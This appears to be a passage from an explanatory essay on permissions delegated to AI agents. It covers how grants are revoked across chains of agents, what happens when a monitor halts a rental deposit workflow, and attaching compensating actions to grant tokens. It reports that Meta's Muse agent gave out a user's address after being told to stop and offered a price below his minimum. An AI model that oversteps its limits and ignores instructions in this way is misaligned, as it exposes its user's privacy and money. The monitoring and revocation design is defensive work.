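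Meta's finding may be correct without addressing the problem. The permission covered sending messages, but Robb hadn't realised that a message could commit him to a sale or tell a stranger where he lives. A better design would require separate approval for actions that can't be undone. Muse could always tell buyers whether the keyboard was available, but it would need Robb's approval for each buyer before giving out his address.

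A clearer prompt wouldn't have prevented every problem. Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that, for another item, Muse suggested Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum, which Meta acknowledged as the agent's error. Robb also told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it, but it gave the address to five people. A model can fail to follow an instruction given in a chat. Narrowing the grant, by taking the address out of the template or withdrawing the standing permission, would have made the software enforce the change.

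Robb eventually disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He made up with the buyer, who came back and bought something else, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*.

### Revocation through a chain of agents

Disconnecting one agent is fairly simple, but when an agent has passed part of its authority to others, withdrawing the original grant must also end every grant derived from it. This follows from attenuation, the rule that a derived grant can't permit more than the grant it came from. A revoked grant permits nothing, so any permission left further down the chain would exceed it.

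Queued work makes this urgent. Suppose that at 10 a.m. the accounts assistant gives a second agent twelve payments to send at 4 p.m. At 11 a.m. the finance manager discovers the fraud and revokes the assistant's grant. If the second agent's own grant stays valid, it will still send all twelve payments at 4 p.m., although the assistant that ordered them no longer has any authority.

To prevent this, Tran-Truong and colleagues designed DelegateGuard so that revoking a grant also marks all its descendants as revoked. The monitor has to check the whole chain at four, when the payment would leave, because every grant was still valid at ten.

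In the five tests with a cancelled task, the fixed allowlist permitted every stale action because the destination was still on the list, and label-flow control permitted them all too. DelegateGuard's cascading revocation permitted none. The output monitor also stopped them, but it would have blocked the same messages before the task was cancelled. Five cases are few, and they confirm that the mechanism works as designed but don't show how it would perform in a large company.

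The test also put every action through one monitor. Some tokens are useful because a service can verify them without contacting the issuer, but Bhatia and Neuman point out that this makes immediate revocation difficult, since the service can't learn that the issuer has withdrawn a token. Short lifetimes limit the damage, so a stolen ten-minute token works for at most ten minutes after the firm revokes the grant behind it. The alternative is an online check before each important action, which is slower and fails if the connection is down. The firm must also tell its counterparties that the agent's authority has ended.

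Revoking an agent's permissions also interrupts legitimate work. Eleven of the twelve queued payments may be valid. The firm should keep the cancelled jobs in a list so that somebody can approve them again under a new grant.

### A correct stop that costs the deposit

A stop can do damage that nobody can reverse. Bhatia and Neuman's example of the renter who loses a holding deposit shows how this can happen even when each check works correctly:

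1. The renter gives an assistant permission to pay a deposit up to a set limit and to send only the documents that the application requires.
2. The assistant pays the deposit, which takes the flat off the market. The letting agency keeps the money if the application isn't completed. Checks on the applicant's identity, job and finances normally come after this payment.
3. The assistant hands the collection of documents to the agency's own agent.
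4. Because of an outdated permission or a planted instruction, the agency's agent demands the renter's complete bank history and biometric identification.
5. The monitor detects that this exceeds the second permission, ends the whole workflow and records the violation.
6. The application lapses and the renter loses the deposit.

One could object that a renter who refused the demand in person would lose the deposit anyway. Bhatia and Neuman answer that a person could negotiate, complain to somebody more senior at the agency, or decide that the flat is worth the loss of privacy, whereas the monitor makes that decision without asking the renter.

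They propose that before the system stops at a point where money is at stake, it should give the user a short summary of what it has completed, what it has undone, what is still pending and what nobody can reverse. The assistant might tell the renter that it has paid a €400 deposit but sent no documents, and that the application stays open until Friday, after which the agency will keep the deposit. The renter can then choose which loss to accept.

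The example depends on the monitor ending everything at step 5. A monitor could instead refuse the extra documents and leave the application open, which would protect the renter's data without giving up the deposit yet. Offering the choice is also risky, because a dishonest agency could collect deposits first and then use them to press applicants for data. The summary should therefore begin with the third option of sending the agreed documents and asking a person at the agency to accept them.

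Bhatia and Neuman leave open what should happen if the renter is asleep or offline. A sensible default would be to wait until the deadline and then withhold the data, because losing €400 would hurt the renter less than giving away a fingerprint, which can't be replaced.

### Attach the remedy to the grant

When an action can be undone, the harder problem is making sure that some agent knows how to undo it and has permission to. Databases have long used a technique called sagas for this. A saga divides a long process into steps and pairs each with a *compensating action*, which undoes the step or makes up for it if a later one fails. For example, if a program books a hotel and then can't find a flight, it cancels the hotel booking.

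Some agent systems already keep compensating actions in their work plans. Bhatia and Neuman want to put them in the token that represents the grant, so that a permission to incur a cost comes with instructions for repairing it. The letting agency's agent never saw the assistant's plan, and only the token passes from one company to the other. Whoever issues the token would decide on the remedy in advance, so the agent that discovers a failure wouldn't have to improvise. Bhatia and Neuman note that the main token formats of this kind have no place for these instructions.

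At the invented firm, the remedies might look like this:

| Permission | Compensating action | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a delivery slot | cancel the reservation | the supplier may have turned another customer away |
| Schedule a payment for four o'clock | cancel it before four | nothing, if the cancellation arrives in time |
| Pay an invoice immediately | ask the bank to recall the transfer | the payee may have moved the money |
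| Send a supplier's bank details | ask the recipient to delete them | the recipient has already seen them |

Filling in the last column before issuing a grant shows which permissions need a prompt or a delay before the agent uses them. No compensating action returns the renter's deposit, so that payment needs a prompt or a delay.

The proposal conflicts with cascading revocation unless the firm plans ahead. If revoking the assistant's grant ends every permission below it, the supplier's agent also loses the permission to cancel the delivery slot. Either the agent has to keep the right to cancel after it loses the right to reserve, or the firm's own monitor has to do the cancelling. The agent's right to cancel also needs limits, since a hijacked agent could otherwise cancel deliveries the firm needs.

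Rerunning a failed step is no substitute for repairing the damage, because the agent may write a slightly different request the second time and the bank could treat it as a new payment. Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that when several companies share a workflow, it is unsettled who has the legal duty to carry out the remedy.

### Cheap recovery may weaken the first check

Bhatia and Neuman worry that their own proposal may lead developers to let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants, because fewer prompts make a product more pleasant to use and software can easily undo mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when somebody else bears some of the consequences. The developer benefits from the smoother product, while others have to deal with the constant reversals and any harm that the reversals don't repair.

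Under the cost-based threshold for alerts, a smaller preventable loss justifies somewhat fewer reviews. But counting only the developer's share of that loss would be a mistake. For example, releasing a held payment costs the developer nothing, but the firm may have spent a morning on the phone with its bank.

To offset this, they want every reversal to count permanently against the agent that caused it, even when no harm remains. They compare this rule to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses. But those programmes often protect the people who report. If each reversal lowers an agent's reputation, its operator has a reason to leave a mistake alone and hope that nobody complains.

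Bhatia and Neuman argue for all of this but haven't tested whether remedies attached to grants would work across companies, and they call the moral hazard a hypothesis. Researchers still dispute whether safety measures encourage risk-taking, even for seat belts, where they have studied the question for decades. A firm could check for the effect in its own records by comparing how many of every thousand assistant actions had to be reversed before and after it introduced automatic remedies. Easier reversals would raise this count even if the assistant made no more mistakes, so a reviewer should also examine a random sample of actions from both periods.
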